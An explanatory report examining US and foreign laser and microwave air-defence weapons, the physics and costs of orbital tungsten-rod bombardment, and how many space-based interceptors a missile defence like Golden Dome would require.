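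The Pentagon did not release the number of targets, their speeds, the ranges or the weather. It also did not say which weapon destroyed which target. That is a serious omission, because a cruise missile destroyed by the 300-kilowatt laser would be news, unlike a small drone destroyed by the 20-kilowatt one. A perfect score means little without the number of attempts, since a weapon that fails one time in four would still hit ten targets out of ten about 6% of the time. If Hegseth's account is right, the test showed that on a desert range, on a day the Pentagon chose, these weapons can destroy some drones and cruise missiles.

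The same visit included what Lopez calls the first milestone test of Golden Dome. Hegseth praised an automated system that had "flawlessly" found, tracked and destroyed many incoming threats. Two months later Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, described the aims of its first tests more modestly in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He said the tests "were designed to validate software" and new links between sensors and weapons, over larger distances than the military had tried before.

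The two accounts are compatible, because a test of command software can end with weapons hitting real targets. If Gibson is right about the purpose, the most important result was that a sensor could quickly pass a target to a suitable weapon elsewhere. That would help a laser, which has only seconds to act, but would not increase the beam's power or range. Gibson promised larger tests over the following year if Congress funded them.

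### Microwave weapons

Leonidas, made by the company Epirus, is a flat panel of antennas that sends out microwave pulses to disable small drones. The Army bought four prototypes for $66.1 million, or about $16.5 million each, and later added two more. It told the Congressional Research Service in early 2026 that it planned no further purchases.

Epirus announced in August 2025 that its microwave weapon, Leonidas, had brought down all 61 drones in a demonstration in Indiana, 49 of them with a single pulse. A laser that takes nine seconds per drone would need more than seven minutes of firing to stop 49. But Epirus chose the test conditions, and an enemy could shield its drones. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2025 that a truck-mounted radio-wave weapon had defeated more than 100 drones across its trials, at ranges of up to a kilometre.

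So it is odd that the Army stopped buying. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask for the reasons, which the Army has not published. GAO had reported that senior leaders would decide whether to invest further or drop the project. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether users were dissatisfied with the weapon or the Army simply chose to spend the money elsewhere. Little has been published about the Air Force's microwave prototype, THOR, either. GAO noted in 2023 that THOR had finished two years of testing.

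A newer approach puts the microwave source on a small interceptor that flies close to the drones. Raytheon has built a version of its Coyote interceptor that does this, and Laser Wars lists it among the weapons at White Sands. Flying closer puts more power on the target, but losing the interceptor reduces the cost advantage.

### Israel, Britain and others

Israel has the best claim to have used lasers in combat. Its government confirmed in 2025 that its forces had shot down Hezbollah drones with lasers during the earlier fighting in Lebanon, according to Ynetnews' *In first-ever operational use, Israel reveals it shot down Hezbollah drones*. Those lasers were related to Iron Beam but less powerful. Iron Beam is a larger, trailer-mounted system with a reported power of 100 to 150 kilowatts, according to TWZ's *Israel’s Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones*. The military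 received the first operational one on December 28, 2025, according to Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025).

The record since then is confusing. In March 2026, after Hezbollah joined the war with Iran, a clip spread online that seemed to show Iron Beam destroying a drone. Ynetnews' *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel’s Iron Beam* reported it with the caution "if confirmed", and Army Recognition could not establish whether the footage showed a laser. According to CTech, Israel was deliberately saying little about how it made interceptions or how often they succeeded.

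In August, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reported that the system was still not operational. Zomer's Hebrew-language report adds that the military had received only one system. The March clip may have shown another weapon, or an early trial in combat. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* has since reported plans to give Iron Beam a bigger role by the end of the year. The public evidence so far supports the claim that Israel has used smaller lasers against drones, but not that it regularly uses a 100-kilowatt laser against rockets.

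Britain's DragonFire is at an earlier stage. It first fired at full power against aerial targets in January 2024, at a range in the Hebrides. In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £316 million contract to put it on warships from 2027, and said it had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour. That speed makes the result relevant to cruise missiles, though the targets were drones. The ministry says the laser can hit a one-pound coin from a kilometre away. This is a good measure of its aim, but it doesn't show how long the beam would need to burn through a target. The range at which DragonFire can do damage is secret.

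Laser Wars reports that China is developing several mobile lasers and exporting some. China also showed a large naval laser, the LY-1, at its military parade in September 2025, but has published no test results. INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president said a Ukrainian-made laser had shot down a jet-powered Russian drone for the first time. If confirmed, this would be unusually difficult, since a laser has less time to destroy a fast drone. Some caution is sensible, because Turkey's ALKA laser was also said to have destroyed a large drone, in Libya in 2019, but experts told The Debrief that there was no evidence a laser had done it.

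### The Airborne Laser

The United States built a laser that shot down ballistic missiles, and then cancelled it. The Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 carrying a chemical laser of about a megawatt, with a large turning mirror in its nose. A reaction between chlorine and hydrogen peroxide excited iodine atoms, which emitted light at 1.3 micrometres. The Air Force started the project in 1996, intending the aircraft to circle outside an enemy's borders and hit missiles in their boost phase.

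The programme took 14 years to reach a successful test. On February 11, 2010, off the coast of California, the aircraft detected a short-range, liquid-fuelled missile soon after launch. It tracked the missile with one weak laser, measured the disturbance in the air with another, and then fired the main beam until the missile's casing failed. The aircraft had destroyed a solid-fuelled rocket about a week earlier. Two longer-range attempts that autumn failed.

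By then the Pentagon had already decided not to build a fleet. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Congress in 2009 that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to fire from a useful range. A beam weakens with distance, so the aircraft's laser could reach only about a fifth to a third as far as needed. To hit missiles launched from Iran, the aircraft would have had to circle inside the country, where a slow, unarmed 747 would not have lasted long. Gates also said the plan called for 10 to 20 aircraft at $1.5 billion each (up to $30 billion in total), plus $100 million a year to operate each one.

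The Pentagon ended the project in 2011, after spending about $5 billion, because of "significant affordability and technology problems", as quoted in Laser Wars. The laser that flew had about a third of the power that the American Physical Society assumed in its 2003 assessment. The February 2010 test was a real achievement and showed that a laser in an aircraft can destroy a missile in flight. But it did almost nothing to establish whether the aircraft was worth having, which depended on range and price.

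### Is the technology "proven"?

Pentagon officials spoke confidently about laser and microwave weapons in 2026. In March one promised to field both at scale within 36 months (Keller, 2026, *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*). In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that the science of laser weapons "is largely done" and that engineering remained. He expected a demonstration as part of Golden Dome in the summer of 2028. Aviation Week's *Directed Energy Proven, Ready To Scale, Pentagon Official Says* reports a similar claim that the technology is ready and the armed services just need to buy it.

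In 2023 GAO found that laser prototypes often had trouble becoming regular programmes, and that the Navy and Air Force, unlike the Army, had no detailed plans for the transition. A weapon that works can still be dropped at this stage. The Marine Corps returned its five Boeing lasers without replacing them, but in July 2026 the Air Force disclosed that it had deployed several of the same type in Europe.

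The Stryker laser failed because of heat and reliability problems, not bureaucracy. The Air Force's plans to put lasers on a fighter and a gunship both ended before either weapon was installed on an aircraft, the gunship laser after "technical challenges". Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants to Demonstrate Battle-Ready Laser Weapons in 2 Years* points out that the Pentagon first shot down a drone with a laser in 1973, and that engineering problems are what have defeated its lasers since. Ellen Pawlikowski, who once managed the Airborne Laser, said that laser people have "a reputation of overpromising and underdelivering".

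It is therefore reasonable to call a 20-kilowatt laser "proven" when it shoots down small drones from a fixed site in good weather. The word is too strong for a laser on a moving vehicle, and far too strong for one that must stop cruise missiles.

The promised 36 months end in March 2029. The Army's contract provides about five E-HEL lasers a year, so it might have a dozen or so by then. Hegseth has said the Pentagon intends to buy "tens to hundreds" of directed-energy weapons. Funding is less of an obstacle than it was, as the Pentagon requested $2 billion for research and development in this field for 2027, compared with about $790 million for 2025. Manufacturing may be the tighter limit, because specialised optics take 12 to 18 months to arrive and some materials come from supply chains that China dominates. Tens of lasers, mostly small ones, look achievable by March 2029, but hundreds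 look unlikely unless the Pentagon places much larger orders soon. The 2028 demonstration could well happen on time, but it would show an early version of the Joint Laser Weapon System, whose development plan runs until 2031.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver new technology of any kind quickly and within budget, which gives little reason to expect laser and microwave programmes to do better.

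### Twelve dollars a shot

The usual argument for lasers is their low price per shot. In 2024 Senator Angus King, objecting to cuts in the Army's laser budget, said that shooting down a $10,000 attack drone might take a $4.3 million naval missile, while a laser could do it for $12. The British government quotes about £10 a shot for its DragonFire laser. These laser figures are plausible. At 35% efficiency, a nine-second shot from a 30-kilowatt laser uses about a fifth of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs a few cents from the grid.

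The laser itself costs rather more. The Army budgeted $17.4 million for each of its first two E-HEL systems. Spreading that price over the drones a laser destroys in its working life gives a fairer comparison:

| Drones destroyed | Purchase price per drone destroyed |
|---|---|
| 10 | $1,740,000 |
| 100 | $174,000 |
| 1,000 | $17,400 |

If each drone would otherwise take a $4.3 million missile, the laser pays for itself after about four drones. It would have to destroy 1,740 to bring its price per kill down to the $10,000 price of a drone. Crews, spare parts and maintenance would add to the cost, as would the guns or missiles that a base still needs for cloudy days. Development is a further cost. By GAO's figures, the Army's requests for the Stryker laser totalled $431.3 million by 2025. If Congress granted all of it, each of the six prototypes cost about $72 million.

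King's comparison also leaves out cheaper alternatives. Ukraine shoots down many attack drones with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. At $3,000 each, an army could buy 5,800 of them for the price of one E-HEL. A laser does hit almost instantly and doesn't need a truckload of ammunition, and its price should fall if factories make more than five a year. But on cost alone, it makes sense mainly where drones arrive in large numbers week after week. Three drones on the Mexican border in August are far too few to justify the price.

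## Could rods dropped from orbit strike targets on the ground?

A tungsten rod from orbit could hit a target on the ground, and a large one would strike about as hard as the biggest conventional bombs, without radioactive fallout. Popular claims that a rod the size of a telephone pole could destroy a deep bunker or flatten a city are mostly wrong. Striking within minutes, as is also popularly imagined, would be very expensive.

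### From Thor to "rods from God"

Jerry Pournelle called his 1950s scheme for dropping rods from orbit "Thor". HDIAC (2022), a Pentagon information service, describes a different Project Thor, begun in 1947, which studied how shell fragments damage aircraft. In 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers considered putting bombs in orbit and concluded that it was better to keep them on Earth. They pointed out that "an object released from a satellite doesn't fall."

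The US Air Force nevertheless explored orbital rods from 1978 to 1988, according to *Feasibility of kinetic orbital bombardment* (Koene, Schouten and Savelsberg, 2024). It made at least one suborbital test flight, from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The work reportedly ended because the generals in charge of fighters did not want a non-nuclear global weapon. A later Air Force study, Vistas, revived the idea, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Arena of Space* reported the claim that such weapons could "penetrate hundreds of feet into the earth". A 1998 Air Force planning document also discussed such weapons, and the rod bundles, by then known as "rods from God", appeared in the 2003 plan.

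### Getting a rod out of orbit

A released rod stays in orbit until a rocket motor slows it down, and the amount of braking largely determines how it arrives.

A small push is enough if the rod can take a long, shallow path down. Szutar (2026), in *Orbital Bombardment*, a US Space Force officer's case for the weapon, puts it at about 150 metres per second from an altitude of 500 kilometres. The drawback is that the rod meets the ground at a shallow angle. For a vertical strike from low orbit, the motor must cancel all of the rod's sideways speed, about 7.7 kilometres per second. The rocket equation gives the mass this takes:

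starting mass = final mass × e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Here e is about 2.718, and a typical solid-fuel motor has an exhaust speed of about 2.9 kilometres per second. The fuel for the small push weighs about 5% as much as the rod, but the fuel for the full stop weighs about 12.5 times as much as the rod, because the motor burns most of the fuel to slow down the rest of it.

In a 2002 study for RAND, Preston and colleagues preferred much higher orbits. A satellite 32,000 kilometres up moves at only 3.2 kilometres per second, so a moderate push sends a rod down steeply. The rod gains speed throughout its fall but takes hours to arrive.

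### How hard a rod would hit

The energy of a moving object is half its mass times its speed squared, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy. One kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 megajoules (million joules).

| Situation | Speed, kilometres per second | Energy per kilogram, megajoules | Compared with TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In low orbit | 7.8 | 30 | 7 times |
| Steep arrival from a high orbit | 6 | 18 | 4 times |
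| Ten times the speed of sound | 3.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 times |
| Fall from a standstill at 500 kilometres | 3.0 | 4.5 | About the same |

The energy in the top row is large, but a motor that stops a rod dead removes nearly all of it, and the fall gives back only about a seventh. The 6 kilometres per second in the second row is roughly the impact speed Preston and colleagues wanted.

The rod in the usual example is 6.1 metres long and 0.3 metres across, weighs about 8.3 tonnes and strikes at ten times the speed of sound. It delivers 48 billion joules, the equivalent of 11.5 tonnes of TNT. Only the very smallest nuclear weapons ever made are comparable, though a Chinese military article from 2020, translated by MEMRI (2023), likens the rod to a tactical nuclear weapon. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, as much as about 1,300 rods. The rod is closer in energy to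 the American MOAB, a bomb of nearly ten tonnes that a cargo aircraft can drop.

Koene and colleagues also calculated that a rod 8 metres long and 0.4 metres across, about twice as heavy as the usual one, would cause a magnitude 2.5 earthquake, which most people nearby would not notice. They conclude that orbital rods do not even resemble weapons of mass destruction.

### Through the atmosphere

A rod falling straight down has to push through about ten tonnes of air for every square metre of its front. A 6.1-metre tungsten rod has 117 tonnes of metal behind each square metre, so the air hardly slows it. The air slows a compact shape much more. Preston and colleagues calculated that a ten-tonne tungsten ball entering steeply at 11 kilometres per second would keep only 11% of its energy. The angle also matters, because a path 10 degrees above the horizontal crosses nearly six times as much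 air as a vertical one.

Heating increases with the cube of speed and is worst in the dense air near the ground. Tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, but the nose would still lose material. If it wore away unevenly, the rod would generate lift and drift off course. Preston and colleagues therefore expected the nose to need active cooling, with a fluid seeping out through pores and evaporating. They also wanted the rod to descend at an angle of at least 60 degrees below the horizontal, because a flatter path magnifies aiming errors.

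Accuracy matters more for a rod than for a bomb. A long rod does nearly all its damage in a narrow hole straight ahead, so one that lands ten metres from a bunker may leave it intact. Steering on the way down is difficult because the hot gas around the rod blocks radio signals. Koene and colleagues conclude that guidance "may not be feasible". They doubt that anyone could build a target-seeking sensor that survives the heat, and they warn that a sharp turn might break the rod.

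That is probably too pessimistic for fixed targets. Inertial sensors, which work out position by measuring the rod's acceleration, need no outside signal, and Preston and colleagues note that re-entry vehicles can manoeuvre to correct guidance errors, though this adds complexity and uses some energy. A moving ship is harder to hit because at 30 knots it covers about 150 metres in ten seconds. The attacker would have to predict its course for the last part of the fall or send several rods at once.

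### Why more speed does not mean a deeper hole

At several kilometres per second, the pressure where the rod meets the target is far greater than the strength of either material, and both flow almost like liquids. The tip of the rod wears away as the hole gets deeper, and the hole stops growing soon after the rod is used up. A faster rod digs faster but also wears away faster. The two effects cancel, which leaves a simple rule:

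depth = rod length × √(rod density ÷ target density)

The rule comes from equating the pressures on the two sides of the contact between rod and target. If the rod moves at speed v and the bottom of the hole at speed u, then the rod's density times (v − u)² equals the target's density times u². The rod is used up in a time equal to its length divided by (v − u). The depth of the hole is that time multiplied by u, and the pressure equation reduces this to the formula, which does not include the rod's speed.

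Tungsten is about eight times as dense as concrete and two and a half times as dense as steel. A one-metre rod can therefore penetrate about 2.8 metres of concrete or 1.6 metres of steel, close to the figures Preston and colleagues give. The 6.1-metre rod would penetrate about 17 metres of concrete. A rod would have to be about 22 metres long to penetrate 200 feet (61 metres) of concrete, the least that "hundreds of feet" could mean.

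Experiments support the rule for steel. In American tests that fired tungsten rods into armour at 1.3 to 4.5 kilometres per second, the depth rose with speed and then levelled off. In concrete and rock, a slower rod may go deeper than a faster one because it stays solid instead of eroding. According to Szutar, Sandia National Laboratories found in experiments in the 1960s that even in the hardest materials, penetration was greatest at 1 to 1.5 kilometres per second, well below the speed of a rod from orbit.

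Researchers at the North University of China tested the idea more directly by firing tungsten rods at concrete at up to 3 kilometres per second. Chen reports in *China’s hypersonic tungsten rod experiment challenges the US ‘rods from God’* that such a weapon might be a less effective bunker buster than people had thought. A bulletin by Harrison and Wilgus (2023) goes further, saying the finding shows that very fast projectiles are not a viable way to attack underground facilities.

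Rods do even worse on the path down that takes the least fuel. Koene and colleagues simulated the full descent from orbit, including the chance that a rod bounces off. The rod that went deepest into concrete was only 56 centimetres long and penetrated 1.79 metres. Longer rods keep more of their speed, but they hit at a shallower angle, and much of their length is wasted. In the same model, rods delivered by a bomber or a long-range missile penetrated further, mainly because they arrived more steeply.

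These limits explain the target list in the RAND study. Preston and colleagues thought rods could destroy large ships, missile silos, hardened aircraft shelters, tall buildings, fuel tanks and ammunition bunkers, all of which are vulnerable to a hole a few metres deep. They ruled out runways, most bridges and deeply buried bunkers, although enthusiasts mention deep bunkers most often.

### What it costs to put a rod in orbit

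Szutar gives a launch price of about $1,500 per kilogram on a Falcon Heavy rocket in late 2025. The table applies that price, and a future price of $500 per kilogram, to the usual 8.3-tonne rod. It leaves out the cost of the satellite, the guidance equipment, the braking motor's casing and the rod itself.

| Way down | Mass to launch | Cost at $1,500 per kilogram | Cost at $500 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
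| Shallow path | 8.7 tonnes | $13 million | $4.4 million |
| Full stop, vertical fall | 112 tonnes | $169 million | $56 million |

A prompt strike requires many rods in orbit, because any one satellite is usually out of reach of the target. Preston and colleagues examined a claim that rods could hit anywhere within 12 minutes. A rod can fall that quickly only if its target is almost beneath it, so covering the globe would take 40 to 150 satellites. If each carried a single rod and enough fuel for a full stop, launching them would cost between $6.7 billion and $25 billion at today's price. They could put only one rod, or a few, on any one place at short notice. A strike within an hour would still require 30 to 70 weapons in orbit for each one in reach, while allowing two or three hours would reduce that number to about six.

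Unlike a rod in orbit, a ground-based missile stays in place until launch, and it needs less launch mass to deliver the same weight. Preston and colleagues estimated that each kilogram of weapon delivered requires 16 to 60 kilograms at launch for a ballistic missile, compared with 55 to 140 for a rod in a circular orbit. The missile can carry an explosive warhead or the same rod. According to Dauntless Space, a one-tonne inert weapon arriving at seven times the speed of sound has the energy of 688 kilograms of TNT, comparable to a modern cruise missile.

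Weapons in orbit have one advantage over long-range missiles. A country that sees a missile coming cannot tell whether the warhead is nuclear, and may respond as if it were. Preston and colleagues thought that weapons coming from space would be easier to distinguish from nuclear missiles. They also suggested a cheaper solution, basing conventional missiles in a visibly different way from nuclear ones.

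### Szutar's comparison with a bomber raid

Szutar offers the most detailed recent argument that orbital rods are affordable. He compares them with Midnight Hammer, the American raid of June 2025 in which B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large penetrating bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites. Szutar counts only 12 bombs, so his orbital version uses 12 eight-metre rods. He estimates that the raid cost $817 million, including a share of the price of the aircraft, and that the orbital version would cost $947 million. He concludes that the United States should invest in rods because launch prices are falling and rods put no pilots at risk.

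Both totals contain errors. Szutar calculates that seven B-2s flying for 30 hours each make 210 flight hours, then multiplies by seven again. Correcting this lowers the cost of the raid to about $628 million. The error in the orbital total is much larger. He allows 33 tonnes for each rod and its braking fuel, but a rod of that size weighs about 17 tonnes, and bringing it to a complete stop with the kind of motor he assumes elsewhere would take more than 200 tonnes of fuel. Launching 12 rods with their fuel would cost about $4.2 billion, not $582 million, and would need the lift capacity of more than 40 Falcon Heavy flights, not six.

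The corrected orbital version costs about seven times as much as the raid and, by Szutar's own figures, performs worse. He says the bombs can get through 200 feet of concrete, and cites a calculation by Koene and colleagues that a vertical eight-metre rod would reach a depth of 32 metres, or 105 feet. He also assumes that a satellite can strike up to 1,300 kilometres to either side of its path, but a rod that loses all its orbital speed lands almost directly beneath the satellite.

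Szutar's argument about the trend in launch prices is stronger. He cites a Citi forecast that launches in 2040 could cost $300 per kilogram in the worst case and $30 in the best. With the corrected masses and his other costs unchanged, the 12 rods would cost about $1.2 billion at the higher price and $440 million at the lower one. Very cheap launches could therefore make the rods cheaper than the raid, but the rods would penetrate no deeper.

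### Uddin and Driver

In *Strategic Implications of Emerging Weapon Technologies*, Uddin (2025) wants the United States to invest heavily in kinetic bombardment. He argues that rods would arrive with little warning, leave no fallout and destroy underground sites without the escalation that nuclear weapons risk. He concedes that launching them would be very expensive and that they could add to the debris in orbit, but expects research to overcome both problems.

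His physical claims are the weak part. A rod falling from an orbit hundreds of miles up could not exceed about 8 kilometres per second, even with no air in the way, but he gives a speed of 36,000 feet per second, or 11 kilometres per second. His largest example is a 169-tonne rod, some 20 times the weight of the usual one, which he says would release as much energy as nearly 4,000 tonnes of TNT at 50 times the speed of sound, or about 17 kilometres per second. Nothing that falls from Earth orbit can arrive faster than about 11 kilometres per second, so a rocket would have to drive the rod downwards, using an enormous amount of fuel. He also cites crater depths of about 100 feet at ten times the speed of sound and just over 150 feet at 50 times. Even if those depths are right, 25 times the energy would make the crater only about 50% deeper.

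Uddin's strategic argument is better. A state without nuclear weapons might want rods as a deterrent that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not cover, and he gives Brazil as a hypothetical example. Preston and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2002, though they took no position for or against space weapons. They thought rods would interest the United States little, because it could already hit the same targets in other ways. But they thought a country without bombers and aircraft carriers like America's might use a few dozen rods to threaten the US Navy's large ships, and that defending against the rods would be very hard. They judged the technology to be within reach of China and India. China has since fielded land-based ballistic missiles that can threaten the same ships without putting weapons in orbit.

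*Analysis of a Kinetic Orbital Bombardment System* (Driver, 2025), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis about a possible maritime war with China, also focuses on ships. Driver proposes 36 satellites at an altitude of 300 kilometres, able to hit any point on Earth within 12 to 27 minutes. Each strike would deliver a billion joules, equivalent to about 240 kilograms of TNT, for an estimated $119,000. Rods this small avoid the highest launch costs, but at $1,500 per kilogram, $119,000 launches only about 80 kilograms. An 80-kilogram rod would have to strike at 5 kilometres per second to deliver a billion joules, and launching it would use the whole $119,000, leaving nothing for the satellite, the braking fuel or the rod itself. The estimate therefore seems to need much cheaper launches than today's.

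### Is anyone building them?

No government is publicly known to have a programme to build orbital rods. Chen found no evidence that any country had developed or deployed them, and in February 2026 Szutar was still urging the United States to start a programme. The 2020 Chinese article attributed the lack of such weapons to the difficulty of guiding the rods precisely and the cost of launching the tungsten. The Air Force's work up to 1988 is the closest thing to a programme on the public record, and it may have produced findings that no one has published.

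## How many interceptors in orbit would it take to stop a missile?

Unlike orbital rods, orbital interceptors have a government programme and billions of dollars in funding. To stop one long-range missile from North Korea, the United States would need between about 400 and 3,600 interceptors in orbit, depending on the type of missile and how quickly the defence reacts. It would need that many because nearly all of them would be out of reach when the attack came. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take about ten times as many.

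Interceptors would be put in orbit to get close to a missile during its boost phase, when it is over the attacker's territory or a neighbour's. Ships and aircraft have to stay farther away to avoid air defences. The American Physical Society considered a solid-fuelled missile launched at Boston from north-central North Korea. An interceptor fired without delay from the nearest safe position at sea or in the air would arrive too late, even if it reached 5 kilometres per second. A satellite can be much closer because it passes over North Korea and China.

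### From launch to collision

The society's physicists modelled two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. Solid-fuelled missiles generally burn out sooner, which leaves the defence much less time.

| Event | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel), seconds after launch | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel), seconds after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 30 | 45 |
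| Computers know its path well enough to fire | 45 | 65 |
| Latest collision that protects Alaska | 145 | 260 |
| Latest collision that protects the northern states | 155 | 275 |
| Latest collision that protects the rest of the mainland | 165 | 285 |
| Engines burn out | About 170 | 289 |

Infrared satellites detect the missile by its hot exhaust, but cloud can hide the exhaust until the missile has climbed to about 7 kilometres, which takes a solid-fuelled missile about 30 seconds. Computers then track it for another 15 seconds to estimate where it is going. This schedule leaves no time for anyone to decide whether to fire. If an officer took 30 seconds to check that the launch was real, the interceptor would lose a quarter of its flying time.

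The interceptor then leaves the satellite that supplied it with power and communications. In the society's model, it accelerates at ten times Earth's gravity, so it takes about 41 seconds to reach its full speed of 4 kilometres per second. Its front end, the kill vehicle, separates and steers into the missile. By then the missile may be travelling at 6 kilometres per second, still accelerating and perhaps swerving. The kill vehicle needs a sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, to tell the missile's body from its exhaust, and enough fuel to change its velocity by at least 2.5 kilometres per second.

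The interceptor has to hit the missile before its engines stop, because after that the warhead is already moving fast enough to reach its target. A hit a few seconds before the engines stop makes the warhead fall short but does not necessarily destroy it. A warhead aimed at the United States from North Korea could come down in China, Russia, Canada or a nearer part of the United States, and it might still explode. The American Physical Society calls this the shortfall problem and did not try to solve it.

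### Counting the satellites

These times allow a rough estimate of the absentee ratio, the number of satellites that must be in orbit for one to be in reach. Against the solid-fuelled missile, an interceptor fired at 45 seconds must arrive by 165 seconds, which gives it 120 seconds of flight. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* gives flight times of about 100 to 200 seconds for interceptors of all kinds.

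An interceptor flying at 4 kilometres per second for 120 seconds travels 480 kilometres. It also keeps the satellite's orbital motion, so it can reach any point within 480 kilometres of where the satellite would have been at the moment of collision. A circle of that radius has an area of π × 480², or about 0.72 million square kilometres. The satellites are spread over a sphere 500 kilometres above the ground, which has a radius of 6,871 kilometres and an area of 4π × 6,871², or about 593 million square kilometres. Dividing the sphere's area by the circle's gives about 820, the number of satellites needed for each interceptor in reach.

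The π cancels, which leaves a short formula:

satellites per interceptor in reach = 4 × (radius of orbit ÷ reach)²

Because the reach is squared, halving the flying time quadruples the number of satellites.

| Interceptor speed | Flying time | Reach | Satellites per interceptor in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kilometres per second | 220 seconds | 880 kilometres | 240 |
| 4 kilometres per second | 120 seconds | 480 kilometres | 820 |
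| 4 kilometres per second | 90 seconds | 360 kilometres | 1,460 |
| 4 kilometres per second | 60 seconds | 240 kilometres | 3,280 |
| 6 kilometres per second | 120 seconds | 720 kilometres | 360 |

The formula underestimates the number of interceptors needed, for several reasons. It treats the interceptor as reaching full speed at once, but the 41 seconds of acceleration reduce its reach by about 80 kilometres, which raises the number needed from 820 to about 1,200. Circles must also overlap to cover a surface, which adds at least 21%. The formula leaves out the difference in height between the satellite and the missile, and it assumes that every interceptor works.

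The simple formula also assumes that the satellites cover the whole globe, which makes its estimate higher. Satellites that don't have to defend against launches near the poles can stay within 45 degrees of the equator, an area that makes up 71% of the globe. The American Physical Society's fuller model uses such orbits and still gives 1,600 interceptors for a single Hwasong-18, about twice the simple formula's estimate.

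### Why the published numbers differ

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of a missile defence system that would meet President Trump's order of January 2025. The Pentagon had not published its own design, so the budget office devised one with 7,800 interceptor satellites, which could engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* reports a calculation by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two in reach of every point on Earth, with the second there in case the first misses.

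The totals are easier to compare after dividing each by the number of interceptors it keeps in reach.

| Estimate | Attack | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors in orbit for each one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | One Hwasong-15, immediate firing | 400 | 400 |
| American Physical Society | One Hwasong-18, immediate firing | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| American Physical Society | One Hwasong-18, 30 seconds to decide | 3,600 | 3,600 |
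| American Physical Society | Ten Hwasong-18s, immediate firing | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Ten missiles, two shots at each | 7,800 | 390 |
| Harrison | One missile, two shots on average | 1,900 | 950 |
| Stein and colleagues | 110 missiles from one Chinese silo field, 4 kilometres per second, 30-second reaction | 27,319 | 250 |

The budget office's system is the one critics most often call unaffordable, yet it needs fairly few satellites per shot. Putting its figure of 390 per shot into the formula gives each interceptor a reach of about 700 kilometres. Against a missile that burns for three minutes, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres per second could cover nearly that distance only if it fired about 15 seconds after the missile's launch. Stein and colleagues also infer a reaction time of about 15 seconds from the budget office's numbers, and they think achieving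 it would take a breakthrough in sensors. The American Physical Society allows twice as long just to detect a solid-fuelled missile. On the society's assumptions, two shots at each of ten Hwasong-18s would take about 32,000 interceptors.

The Chinese case needs few interceptors per shot for a different reason. Stein and colleagues assume the missiles burn for 190 seconds, which gives the interceptors 160 seconds to fly, and they count only the latitudes that contain the silos. Their model also gives each interceptor its full speed immediately, which they say favours the defender and understates the number needed.

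All these numbers grow in proportion to the size of the attack, as long as the missiles leave the same region at about the same time. *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock* (Erwin, 2025) reports that in Harrison's online simulator, stopping five missiles takes 5,000 interceptors and stopping 250 takes 250,000. An attacker would have no reason to space the launches more than about 200 seconds apart, because other satellites would then move into place to replace those that had fired, and a constellation big enough for one missile could take on a whole series.

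### What 7,800 satellites would cost

The budget office estimated that the whole defence system would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars, including $743 billion for the interceptor satellites. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes enough of the assumptions to reproduce the figure.

Each satellite costs an average of $22 million, so the first 7,800 cost about $172 billion. They have to orbit at 300 to 500 kilometres to be close enough to their targets, and the thin air at that height drags them down after about five years. The Pentagon would have to replace 1,560 a year and buy about four complete sets in 20 years. That makes 31,200 satellites, which the budget office rounds to 30,000, at a cost of $660 billion to $690 billion. Its $723 billion estimate for acquisition also includes development. Operating the constellation for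 20 years at $1 billion a year adds the last $20 billion.

The first set alone would take up nearly all of the $185 billion that the administration says Golden Dome will cost. The budget office acknowledges that the two figures probably cover different periods and equipment. Without the interceptors, the office's 20-year total falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026).

The budget office assumed a future launch price of $500 per kilogram and found that launch came to less than 5% of the total cost. Even free launches would therefore save little, unless lower prices also changed how engineers built the satellites. The budget office's figures also imply that each satellite weighs no more than about two and a half tonnes.

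Stein and colleagues made almost the opposite assumptions. They used today's launch price of about $4,200 per kilogram and an interceptor price of $1.3 million, which they call the extreme low end. Their 27,319 satellites for the Chinese silo field would cost $118 billion, mostly for launch. The same constellation would cost about $600 billion at the budget office's $22 million each, and about $45 billion at $1.3 million each and $500 per kilogram. The hardware price is the largest cost uncertainty, and nobody has yet built these satellites in quantity.

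Compared with the cost of existing interceptors, $1.3 million looks far too low. The kill vehicle on the ground-based interceptors that now defend the United States costs about $60 million in today's money. The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, a complete interceptor, costs $27 million to $30 million. Factories make both in small numbers, so mass production should bring prices down, but even the SM-3's price would have to fall by about 95% to reach $1.3 million.

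An attacker's costs are much lower. The American Physical Society estimated that one more long-range missile costs about $20 million, based on the price of an American Minuteman III. On the budget office's figures, the defender would need another 780 satellites to counter it, costing about $17 billion before any replacements. The $20 million excludes the warhead and launcher, but even at five times that price, the attacker would spend less than 1% as much as the defender.

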